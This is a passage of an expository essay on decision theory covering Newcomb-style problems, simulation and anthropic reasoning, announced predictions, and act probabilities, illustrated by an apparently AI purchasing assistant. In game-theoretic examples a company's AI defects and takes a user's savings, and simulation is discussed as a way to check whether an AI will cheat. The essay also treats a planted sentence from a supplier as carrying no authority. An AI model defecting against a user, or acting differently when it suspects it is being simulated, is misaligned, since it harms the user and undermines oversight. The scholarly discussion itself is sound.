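This uncertainty gives CDT a reason to take one box. If the agent is the real one, one-boxing loses 1,000. If it is the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to put 1,000,000 in the box. At even odds, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

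0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

One-boxing is better under CDT whenever the probability of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001. The dominance argument fails because the agent can no longer be sure that the box has already been filled. If the agent is the copy, it hasn't been. Neal had already proposed this in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He added that the friend behind the boxes may not exist if the agent is a simulation, and that a friend who does exist and understands the situation will now recommend taking only the opaque box.

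The calculation assumes that the simulated copy cares about the real agent's payoff. The copy receives no money, and the predictor will probably switch it off soon after it decides. If an agent cares only about what happens to itself, its output makes no difference to it if it is the copy, so it should decide as if it were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such selfishness bizarre, because the copy has almost the same thoughts as the real agent and is never sure which of the two it is.

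The assumption is easier to defend for the purchasing assistant, because its only goal, the value of the company's order, is the same in every run. In the copy case, suppose that both runs receive the same undated request and the assistant thinks it is equally likely to be in either one. If it is running last night, naming A instead of B raises the value of the order from 6 to 10. If it is running today, its output changes nothing. The causal advantage of A is therefore 0.5 × 4 = 2, and CDT is no longer indifferent. But if a date in the request shows that this is the second run, CDT is indifferent again.

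The real agent and its copies can choose differently, so they shouldn't be treated as one agent making one choice. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations of the agent, each of which can randomize independently, and predicts the choice made by the majority. An agent that always takes one box gets exactly $1,000,000. It does best by taking both boxes about once in 6,000 decisions, which raises its expected payoff by eight cents. A single dissenting simulation doesn't change the majority, while a real agent that takes both boxes gains $1,000. The agent can earn the extra eight cents only if its runs sometimes choose differently.

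### Causal decision theory with beliefs about location

Many predictors don't run a complete simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) investigates whether the same reasoning can work for predictors in general. Anthropic reasoning here means an agent forming beliefs about which of several possible observers it is. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value when an agent evaluates whole policies in advance, counting both what each policy causes and what it indicates about the predictor.

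The second example is a predictor that is right 75% of the time. In advance, the expected payoff is 750,000 for one-boxing and 251,000 for two-boxing. One can model this predictor as tossing a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the box, and if it lands tails, it simulates the agent and follows the result. The agent could then be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails.

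Philosophers disagree about how to divide belief among the three situations, as they do in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a person may wake once or twice without remembering any earlier waking. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for being the simulation. "Thirders" give each situation a probability of 1/3. Under CDT, the expected value of one-boxing is higher by 249,250 for a halfer and about 332,667 for a thirder, so both take one box.

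The agent makes one decision after heads and two after tails, an average of 1.5. Multiplying the thirder's figure of 332,667 by 1.5 gives 499,000, which is the difference between the two policies when judged in advance. The thirder in effect weights each decision by how often it is expected to occur, so the causal gains from all the decisions add up to the gain from the policy.

Cooper and colleagues generalize this. They allow parts of the environment, such as predictors or similar agents, to depend on the agent's policy in almost any smooth way, and they construct beliefs under which the agent might be located in any of those parts. These beliefs give more weight to parts that respond more strongly to a small change in the policy. They prove that a CDT agent with these beliefs that expects to follow a policy sees no causal reason to depart from it exactly when no small shift of probability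 towards any action would raise the policy's value as judged in advance. The best policy always meets this condition, because no shift can improve it.

Other policies can pass it too. In a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dorothea has a twin, Theodora, who reasons similarly but not identically. Each cooperates or defects, and Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time. Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times and loses 2 by cooperating herself. The more likely Dorothea is to cooperate, the more likely Theodora is to do so. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's decisions as a noisy majority vote of three simulations of Dorothea. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

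CDT accepts three policies here: never cooperating, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. Judged in advance, they are worth about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19. The third is the best policy, but the second is the worst. The theorem therefore shows that a CDT agent can justify the best policy, but not that the agent will find it. This gap doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because every increase in the probability of one-boxing helps, so one-boxing is the only policy CDT accepts.

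Cooper and colleagues also prove that some limits on the result can't be removed. The first is that the dependence on the agent's policy must not jump. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent chooses at random. This creates a jump, because the box is full if the agent is certain to one-box and empty if there is any chance that it won't. Cooper and colleagues show that when jumps are possible, there is at least one problem whose best policy CDT can't accept under any reasonable beliefs about location. Beliefs are reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

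The second limit is that the theorem requires the agent and its simulations to randomize independently. If a company re-runs a language model with the same random seed, the sampler makes the same "random" picks in both runs, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The construction also has a philosophical problem. When the predictor really runs the agent, the agent can naturally wonder whether it is the copy. But when the predictor uses a questionnaire, the agent has to suppose that it might be something in the predictor's mind, although nothing there is running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act as it does. But their mathematics doesn't specify why the environment depends on the agent's policy, and it seems to apply equally well to a gene that the policy merely reveals. An agent that used these beliefs in the medical case would have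 to think that it might be the gene. The construction is therefore more convincing as a way to connect CDT with the best policy than as an account of what a predicted agent should believe.

### Games in which players can simulate one another

So far the predictor has followed a fixed rule. If it is another agent with its own goals, it has to decide whether running a simulation is worth the resources, and the agent it might simulate can take that decision into account.

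*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice, who is considering letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and the company gains $150,000. She expects it to defect, so she declines. In a second version, she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do, and the AI either can't tell that it is being simulated or can't react to this.

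In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. In one equilibrium, the company still usually defects and Alice still walks away. In another, Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while the company has the AI defect 7% of the time. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If the AI never defected, simulating would waste money, so Alice would stop, and defecting would become profitable again.

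Cheaper simulation makes the AI defect less often, while Alice simulates just as often. At a cost of $3,000, she would still simulate five times in six, and the AI would defect only 3% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both sides in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated. In games of pure conflict, simulation helps only the simulator, and it can hurt both players when their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

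A player can make simulation less informative by choosing at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) finds that simulating such a player is neither always better nor always worse for the players' combined welfare than simulation that reveals a definite action. Simulating such a player can increase cooperation if, for example, the simulator can choose to trust partially. It doesn't help if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own.

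In these games only one side runs simulations. But in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two AI agents watch a simulation of both of them before they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If there is only one simulation, agents that have watched it know that they are real and that their choices can no longer influence each other, so they defect.

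Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device won't run another. There are then 99 simulated rounds on average for every real one, and an agent can't tell which kind it is in. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen the other defect in a simulation. Defecting benefits an agent only in the real round. In a simulated round, it makes the agents watching defect too, and the defection spreads from level to level until it reaches the real round. Since an agent is almost certainly in a simulation, it does better by cooperating. As in Newcomb's problem, this works only if the simulated agents care about the real payoffs, which Kovarik and colleagues assume.

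The arrangement is provably strategically equivalent to repeating the original game forever, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Known results about repeated games therefore also apply here, including unwelcome ones. For instance, an agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other agent lets itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by ten.

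## Being told what the prediction says

Newcomb's predictor keeps the prediction secret. Telling the agent the prediction can change its output, so a forecast that would have been correct if kept secret may become wrong. The announcement can also give the agent knowledge, such as what is in the opaque box, that EDT's argument for one-boxing assumes it lacks.

### Whether a true prediction can always be announced

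In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. One test subject, Bob, likes to rebel. If he learns that the machine gives him at least a 50% chance of doing something, he doesn't do it, and if he learns that the chance is lower, he does. The machine predicts Bob well until the researchers start showing him its predictions, and then every prediction is wrong.

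Askell traces the problem to three assumptions: one process always predicts correctly, another always does the opposite of the prediction it receives, and someone connects the two. These can't all be true. The halting problem in computer science has the same form. No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because someone could write a program that consults the answer about itself and does the opposite. Askell concludes that deliberation limits prediction. If an agent is free to choose, its choice won't always be predictable, even with full information about the agent and even if it never chooses at random. She doesn't find this very worrying, because her examples all involve predictions that influence what they predict.

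Keeping the prediction secret doesn't always help the predictor. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers a person who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, and who knows everything the predictor knows about him. Suppose this information implied that he would choose A. He could work that out and would then choose B. So the information can't support a correct prediction, even if nobody announces it. This argument fails if the predictor has information that the person lacks. Developers usually have such information about an AI system, because they can test copies of it without showing it the results.

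### The fixed-point theorem

Bob's reaction is extreme. Suppose instead that the purchasing assistant only leans against predictions. When someone tells it that it will name supplier A with probability x, it names A with probability

f(x) = 0.9 − 0.6x

An announcement of 0.9 is wrong, because the assistant then names A with probability 0.36. An announcement of 0.3 is also wrong, because the probability becomes 0.72. A correct announcement x must equal the probability that the assistant names A after hearing it, so x = 0.9 − 0.6x, which gives x = 0.5625.

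A correct announcement exists whenever f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. Since f(x) is a probability, f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1. The difference f(x) − x is therefore zero or more at x = 0, and zero or less at x = 1. Because the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some x from 0 to 1, and announcing that x is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once.

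Two 1954 papers brought this argument into social science. Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon applied it to elections, where a published poll can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would necessarily invalidate itself by changing what people did.

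The theorem assumes that the predicted quantity has upper and lower limits and that the response is continuous. It guarantees that a correct announcement exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding it requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement. More than one announcement can also be correct. If depositors all want to do what they expect the others to do, a trusted forecaster can correctly announce either a bank run or calm.

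Trial and error sometimes finds a prediction that stays accurate after the assistant is told it. If a forecaster first tells the assistant 0.5, and then always announces the frequency that followed the previous announcement, the next predictions are 0.6, 0.54 and 0.576, and they gradually approach 0.5625. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result for models that developers repeatedly retrain on data the models have influenced. Under certain conditions, retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

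A stronger response to the announcement can make this method fail even when a correct announcement exists. Scriven's contrary person does something (100 − r)% of the time whenever the forecast is r%. A forecast of 50% would be correct, although Scriven claimed that this person could falsify statistical forecasts too. A forecaster who started at 30% and announced each observed frequency as the next forecast would alternate between 30% and 70%, never reaching 50%.

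Critics have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think the theorem rarely applies because real social reactions aren't continuous. John D. Barrow, in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot be applied to discrete things such as choices. This is a good objection when the forecast names a definite action, but a probability can vary continuously even when the action can't. Bob also defeats probability forecasts, but only because his response jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 50%.

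A language model's response to an announced prediction can change smoothly or jump, depending on its sampler. Suppose the assistant is told that it will answer "A" with probability x, and its network then gives "A" a probability of 0.9 − 0.6x and "B" the rest. If the sampler draws at random from these probabilities, announcing x = 0.5625 is correct, because the network then gives "A" that same probability. If the sampler always takes the most probable token, the assistant answers "A" when x is below 2/3 and "B" when x is above it. No announcement is then correct, because the actual probability of "A" jumps from 1 to 0 at 2/3 and never equals x.

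*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that the response function doesn't have to be continuous if forecasters choose their announcements partly at random. Forecasters don't need to know the function either, because Perdomo's method learns from the results of earlier announcements. For Bob, the forecaster could announce 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half. Bob always acts after an announcement of 49.9% and never after one of 50%, so he acts half the time, which is very close to the average announcement of 49.95%. Any check that treats 49.9% and 50% as the same forecast will find almost no error. But these forecasts don't help anyone predict what Bob will do today. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match outcomes in this sense and still explain none of the variation in them.

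### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw the million, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent sees the million and so knows what the prediction was.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the agent can already see the money, and taking both yields $1,001,000 while taking one yields $1,000,000. CDT supports taking both, as it does when the box is opaque. EDT now supports it too, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes, because once the agent sees the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about the money.

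The argument for taking one box compares policies. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes when it sees the million will see the million only when the predictor makes a mistake. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 will usually see it. If both agents take the $1,000 when the other box is empty, the policies are worth:

Take both on seeing the million: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

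Take one on seeing the million: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also arrives at $11,000 for an agent that follows CDT or EDT, and points out that the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection now applies to both. It describes an agent that made no commitment beforehand but, on seeing the million, realises it would have liked to commit to taking one box and acts as if it had. Updateless decision theory recommends this because it scores policies without taking the agent's observation into account.

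A more ordinary case, Parfit's hitchhiker, has the same structure. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. But if the driver can tell that he wouldn't pay, she will leave him in the desert.

### Making an observed situation impossible

Defenders of policy-based theories sometimes say that a decision can make an observed situation impossible. Suppose a supplier predicts the purchasing assistant perfectly and sends it only offers that it will accept. When an overpriced offer arrives, the assistant might reason from this that it is bound to accept. But if its policy is to refuse overpriced offers, the supplier won't send one.

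Choosing a response can be useful even if the assistant never carries it out. A program has a definite response to every input, including inputs it will never receive. If the assistant would refuse an overpriced offer, and the other party predicts this and so never makes the offer, then the choice to refuse has prevented the offer without undoing anything that has already happened.

The obvious objection is that this doesn't help someone who is already in the situation. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of a man who can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. FDT says that the man should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it. He also describes a man who knows that having children would make him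 miserable, and whose father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have children, even though he already exists.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT makes agents richer. Whether it does again depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who see the same boxes, those who take both leave with more. Schwarz accepts that an engineer should also count how often each kind of agent sees the million. But he thinks the engineer could often get the same benefits from a CDT agent with different preferences, such as one proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer.

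The objection is weaker if the predictor predicts by running a simulation of the agent that also sees a full box. The agent looking at the million may then be the simulation, so CDT can favour taking one box, as it can when the box is opaque. This gives the agent a reason to give up the $1,000 without disregarding what it sees.

### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case where following a good policy would kill the agent. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left the box empty if she predicted Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She also told the agent in a note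 that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later case.

Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT it should take Left. If the agent's algorithm returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, the predictor would have put nothing in the box, and the agent would have saved $100. FDT violates a principle that MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy. Under this principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain what each act will lead to should take the act with the best result.

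Someone might still defend Left by comparing the expected costs of the two policies. Suppose the agent values its life at $1,000,000. Always taking Left, even when a bomb is visible, has an expected cost of 1,000,000 ÷ 10²⁴ dollars, which is almost nothing. Always taking Right costs about $100. Left is cheaper unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* is a reply to MacAskill, and it led to a long discussion. Defenders of FDT argue that an agent who would take Left almost never sees a bomb, so MacAskill is judging the theory by an event he stipulated to be almost impossible. They compare this to criticising someone who refused to pay $100 for a lottery ticket with a one in a trillion trillion chance of winning $1,000,000, just because the ticket won. The comparison is imperfect because the person refusing the ticket doesn't know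 it will win, whereas the agent can see the bomb.

Another reply is that an agent who sees a bomb should suspect it has been misinformed about the predictor's error rate. If people who take Left find a bomb more than once in 10,000 cases, a policy of taking Left costs more than $100 on average, and policy-based theories also recommend Right. This is a sensible point about any real bomb, but it changes the error rate in MacAskill's case instead of answering the case as he stated it.

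What the simulation saw also matters. If it saw an empty Left box and no note, the agent's best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor puts no bomb there and the real agent almost always pays nothing. In the rare case that the predictor is wrong, the agent pays $100 and lives. So under policy-based theories, an agent that sees a bomb should take Right. The conflict remains only if the simulation, like the real agent, saw the bomb and the note.

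In that version, the possibility of being the simulation helps much less than it did with the million. Taking Left saves the real agent $100 if the agent making the choice is the simulation, and ends a life if it isn't. If a life is valued at $1,000,000, CDT would favour Left only if the odds of being the simulation were above about 10,000 to 1.

Defenders of FDT can accept this result. Before the prediction is made, even a causal decision theorist would want to build an agent with the better policy, as in Newcomb's problem. But MacAskill asks what the agent should do once the bomb is in front of it, and "take Left" is very hard to believe as an answer to that question. He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether FDT is meant to evaluate acts, agents or decision procedures.

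### An assistant told "you will output A"

Suppose supplier B has a discount today, so an order from B is worth 12, while an order from A is still worth 10. The purchasing assistant would normally output B, but its input contains the sentence "You will output A." That sentence could be a forecast, an instruction or a report of what a copy of the assistant did.

If it is a forecast, the assistant shouldn't output A just because A is likely. Askell quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who says it is always a fallacy to argue that you should do something because you are likely to do it. (Whether a deliberating agent can coherently assign probabilities to its own options is a separate question.) But the forecast can be evidence about the suppliers. The forecaster may expect the assistant to choose well and may know that B's discount has ended, which would make an order from B worth 6 again. If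 the assistant assigns probability p to the discount having ended, an order from B is worth 12 − 6p on average, and A is better if p is above 1/3.

If the company has already booked a van to collect from A because of the forecast, and cancelling it would cost 3, the assistant should include that cost and output A. Askell points out that an agent can also have preferences about predictions. If Bob enjoys defying them, it isn't a fallacy for him to take them into account.

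Without a reason of this kind, the assistant should output B and let the forecast be wrong. An assistant that always fulfilled forecasts would let anyone who could write one control the company's orders, and so would an assistant that always defied them, because a supplier could get an order by predicting that its rival would win. If the assistant's output doesn't depend on the announcement, f is constant, and a prediction that would be correct if kept secret is still correct when the forecaster announces it.

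If the sentence is an instruction, outputting B disobeys it rather than making it false. The assistant needs to know who wrote the sentence and whether that person is entitled to direct the order. An instruction from the company's buyer is a reason to output A even if the assistant can't see why A is better. The buyer may know something about the suppliers, or may want the order for reasons that aren't on the price list. The same sentence in an email from supplier A gives no such reason. If the buyer doesn't seem to know about the discount, the assistant can mention it in its answer.

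A report of what a copy did is stronger evidence about the assistant's output than most forecasts are. But as with the two calculators Yudkowsky and Soares describe, one result doesn't cause the other. The assistant should therefore still compare the suppliers, unless the comparison takes more effort than it is worth. If it finds that B is better, its disagreement with the copy is a reason to check both answers. The copy may have run before the discount began, the sampler may have picked an unlikely token, or the assistant may have misread the price list. If the assistant repeated the copy's answer without comparing the suppliers, it would also repeat any mistake the copy made.

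MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every number that would normally have none. Whether it performs the same calculation as an ordinary one depends on what the sign means in that country. This is less of a problem for two runs of one model on the same kind of hardware, since anyone would interpret both sets of outputs the same way.

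The assistant may also learn from the report that the company has already placed the order the copy named. A and B are then equally good under CDT, as in the copy case. They are now equally good under EDT too, because the assistant already knows where the order went. B can still be better under policy-based theories, but only if the copy received the same input, including the sentence "You will output A." If the copy received only the request, the way the assistant responds to the request plus the report had no influence on the order.

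A sender can truthfully report what a copy of the assistant did after reading the same sentence. The sender gives "You will output A" to a copy and passes the sentence on to the assistant only if the copy outputs A. This never works if the assistant is contrarian, and it always works if the assistant goes along with whatever it reads, in which case "You will output B" would work just as well. The sender's success is therefore evidence that A is the better supplier only if the assistant doesn't let the sentence decide its answer.

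## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own choices while deciding

Someone who tells the purchasing assistant "You will output A" may be predicting its choice, and the assistant could make such a prediction itself. Before comparing the suppliers, it might recall that it named A in nine out of ten similar cases and give itself a 90% chance of naming A again. This is an act probability, the probability a deliberating agent assigns to taking one of its own options. Some philosophers think an agent shouldn't have act probabilities for a choice it is still making. One of them, Isaac Levi, coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

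### The weak and strong theses

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) separates two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that an agent making a choice doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi applies both theses only to the choice the agent is making now, so the assistant may still predict what it will output next week.

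In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) objects that the weak thesis is false as Rabinowicz words it. An assistant choosing between A and B can be certain that it will output one or the other, and so can already assign probability 1 to a prediction about its choice. Levi admits this is a quibble. He also distinguishes a probability of 0 from impossibility. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the share of heads has probability 0 of failing to settle at one half, but this is still conceivable. His own weak thesis requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility. With two suppliers the difference hardly matters, and most of the dispute is about the strong thesis.

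The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for anything that depends on the choice. Suppose the paper will arrive by Friday with probability 0.9 if the assistant names A and 0.5 if it names B. If the assistant gives an overall probability of 0.8 to arrival by Friday, its probability of naming A must be

(0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75

An assistant without act probabilities therefore can't have an overall probability for arrival by Friday either.

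The lack of act probabilities may be a less serious problem for EDT than it seems. Conditioning on an act normally involves dividing by the act's probability, but Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have the conditional probabilities without the act probabilities. For example, the assistant can know how likely each supplier is to deliver on time without knowing which one it will name.

In the copy case, the assistant gave a probability of 0.7 to being a program that answers A, which amounts to assigning a probability to its own choice. None of the three theories needs that number to rank the outputs.

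Levi thinks the thesis also removes the conflict between CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows only how often people do what the predictor forecast, it needs a probability for each forecast to work out what its choice indicates about the prediction. It would then have probabilities for its own acts, which the thesis rules out. But his argument doesn't apply if the agent knows how often the predictor is right about one-boxers and about two-boxers, because EDT can use those figures directly.

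### The betting argument

Wolfgang Spohn and Levi both argue from the connection between belief and betting. Spohn's argument, with a repair by Rabinowicz, has three premises:

1. An agent's probability for an event is its betting rate, the ratio of price to prize at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the event.
2. A betting rate doesn't depend on the size of the bet or on whether anyone has offered one.
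3. When an agent considers a bet on an act it is now choosing, its willingness to bet depends on the size of the possible gain, and the offer can change which act it expects to choose.

It follows that the agent has no betting rate for the act, and so no probability.

To see why premise 3 is plausible, suppose someone offers the assistant a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if it names B. The assistant adds any winnings to the value of the order. Normally, it should buy the bet only if it thinks the probability of B is at least 0.2. Since A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, it expects to name A, so it seems it should refuse. But taking the bet changes the choice whose probability the bet was meant to measure. B is then worth 6 − 1 + 5 = 10 and A is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should name B.

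With a prize of 5, taking the bet and naming B is worth 10, the same as refusing the bet and naming A, so the assistant gains nothing by accepting. With a prize of 6, taking the bet and naming B is worth 11, so it should accept. If the price and prize are both halved, to 0.5 and 3, the odds are the same, but taking the bet and naming B is worth only 8.5, so it should refuse. The assistant's decision depends on whether the bet's net gain is more than 4, the difference in value between A and B.

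In the original version, Spohn assumed that the agent is certain it will choose whatever has become the best option. Rabinowicz objects that an agent with this certainty would already be predicting its own choice, contrary to the weak thesis. He therefore assumes only that the agent thinks it will probably choose the best option.

The repaired argument may wrongly rule out probabilities for future outputs too, since a bet on next week's output would also give the assistant a reason to change that output. One could avoid this by supposing that the assistant forgets the bet as soon as it makes it. But the assistant can't forget the bet before choosing the act if it decides on both at the same moment.

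Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, but he rejects premise 1. Bets are one way to measure the strength of a belief, and they fail when offering the bet changes the belief. He also describes an arrangement that avoids this problem, in which the agent commits to a bet without knowing whether it will be the buyer or the seller, so it has no extra reason to choose either act. With a price of 1 and a prize of 5, buying is worth 5P − 1 and selling is worth 1 − 5P, where P is the agent's probability for the act. An agent that judges the commitment by the worse of these two values will accept only if P is 0.2. Rabinowicz concedes that this would rarely work in practice, because the agent would usually have some idea which side it would get.

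Liu and Price reach a similar conclusion in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). Frank Ramsey defined degrees of belief by choices among gambles, and in his theory an agent can't have a degree of belief about an act it is choosing. Other theories of belief can allow the agent to have one.

Levi's version treats the bet and the act as a single choice. The assistant prefers A, so it would pay any price up to 5 for a bet that pays 5 if it names A, because it can take the bet and then name A. Its betting rate for A is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the assistant is certain that it will name A, and by the weak thesis B is no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice, so rules of rational choice would have nothing left to exclude. Levi concludes that the agent shouldn't have act probabilities of this kind.

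Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver might want to change lanes and accelerate to pass a slow vehicle, but wouldn't want to accelerate if he doubted he would change lanes. Likewise, an agent that doubts it will name A has reason to refuse an expensive bet on A. Levi replies that an agent with control over both the bet and the act has no room for such doubts, and that an agent merely wondering what it will do isn't deliberating.

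This reply protects Levi's argument but also limits it. He says explicitly that act probabilities aren't incoherent and that an agent could have them. He concludes that they can't guide choices as other probabilities do, which makes them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

### Whether act probabilities are useful

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't involve betting. An agent chooses the option it values most, however probable that option is. For example, the assistant should prefer an order worth 10 to one worth 6 whether it has a 90% or a 10% chance of naming A. The probabilities of the agent's options therefore play no part in its choice, and there is no reason to attribute them to the agent.

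In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White supports the first step with the example of someone deciding whether to get out of bed. Suppose this person treats the high probability of staying in bed as a reason to get up. If that reason persuades them to get up, the probability is no longer high, so they no longer have the reason.

Rabinowicz replies that act probabilities could be useless without being harmful. If the assistant had good evidence yesterday for a 90% chance of naming A today, starting to deliberate doesn't discredit that evidence. He also thinks act probabilities can be useful, because an agent can save effort by spending less time on an option that looks unattractive and that it is unlikely to choose.

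An agent's probabilities for its own choices can also explain why some deliberation is unstable. In the problem called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted where a man will go and is waiting for him there. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to another city. As he becomes more inclined to flee, it becomes more likely that Death is in the other city, which gives him a reason to stay. Becoming more inclined to stay gives him a reason to flee in the same way.

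Spohn answers that decision theory isn't a theory of how deliberation unfolds. But in this problem, act probabilities also affect which option is better under CDT. If the predictor is perfect and the man thinks he will flee with probability 0.8, he must give the same probability to Death being in the other city. Under CDT, he should then stay. At 0.2 he should flee, and at 0.5 the options are equally good. He can't calculate the causal value of either option without a probability for Death's location, and that probability fixes the probability that he will flee. Spohn's argument therefore works for the purchasing assistant's ordinary choice but not for every choice.

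James Joyce rejects the inference from "I am likely to do A" to "I should do A", but he thinks keeping act probabilities out of the calculation of expected value is enough to block it. According to Liu and Price, he needs act probabilities to explain how an agent reaches a decision. As A starts to look better, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and it has decided once it is certain. Forming a belief about next week's weather this way would be wishful thinking, but a belief about one's own decision can be self-fulfilling, so becoming more confident also provides evidence for the belief. The agent also believes that deciding on A will cause it to do A, so a probability for the decision gives it a probability for the act.

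Liu and Price think much of Joyce's disagreement with Levi is about words. Others would say that what Joyce calls a growing belief is an intention that is still forming. Joyce also holds that a free agent may, while deliberating, ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, which is close to what Levi wanted to say.

### The argument from freedom

Another argument for the thesis is that an agent can deliberate only if it sees each option as up to it. When it predicts its act from evidence, it treats the act as something that will happen to it. So it can't deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time.

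Joyce draws the opposite conclusion from this argument. An agent that sees an act as under its control has to believe that deciding on the act will bring it about, so it needs some beliefs about its own decisions and acts. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, defends act probabilities more generally. He thinks banning them would damage the standard theory of probability, including its rules for conditional probability and for updating beliefs, and he suggests many theoretical roles for them. He also observes that a bookmaker who gives odds on someone's choice doesn't deny that person's freedom, and asks why a person who gives the same odds on her own choice would be denying hers.

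In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek misses why the thesis is attractive because he uses easy choices, such as which wine to order. She borrows a harder example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which someone is considering running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will keep this one would go against her evidence, but it seems insincere to resolve to do something she expects not to do.

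Vavova compares a runner whose record suggests a 30% chance that she will keep training for a race with one who reliably keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be mistaken to treat her own persistence like the lottery, because it is up to her whether she trains. Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction without ruling it out. The first runner can still learn from her record that training will be hard and that she may need help. Vavova admits that she hasn't worked out formally how the same 30% should count differently in the two cases.

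Her example reveals something the choice of wine doesn't, but it concerns choices the runner will make over later months, which Levi already allows agents to predict. It doesn't show that the runner lacks a probability for the decision she is making today.

White considers when it is legitimate to predict one's own later choices. He imagines a friend who has just received a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away, though he agrees that it would be better to save it. The friend is speculating about what he will do when he should be deciding. But people also have to manage their faults, so someone who is likely to say something cruel to his mother on the phone may do better to email her.

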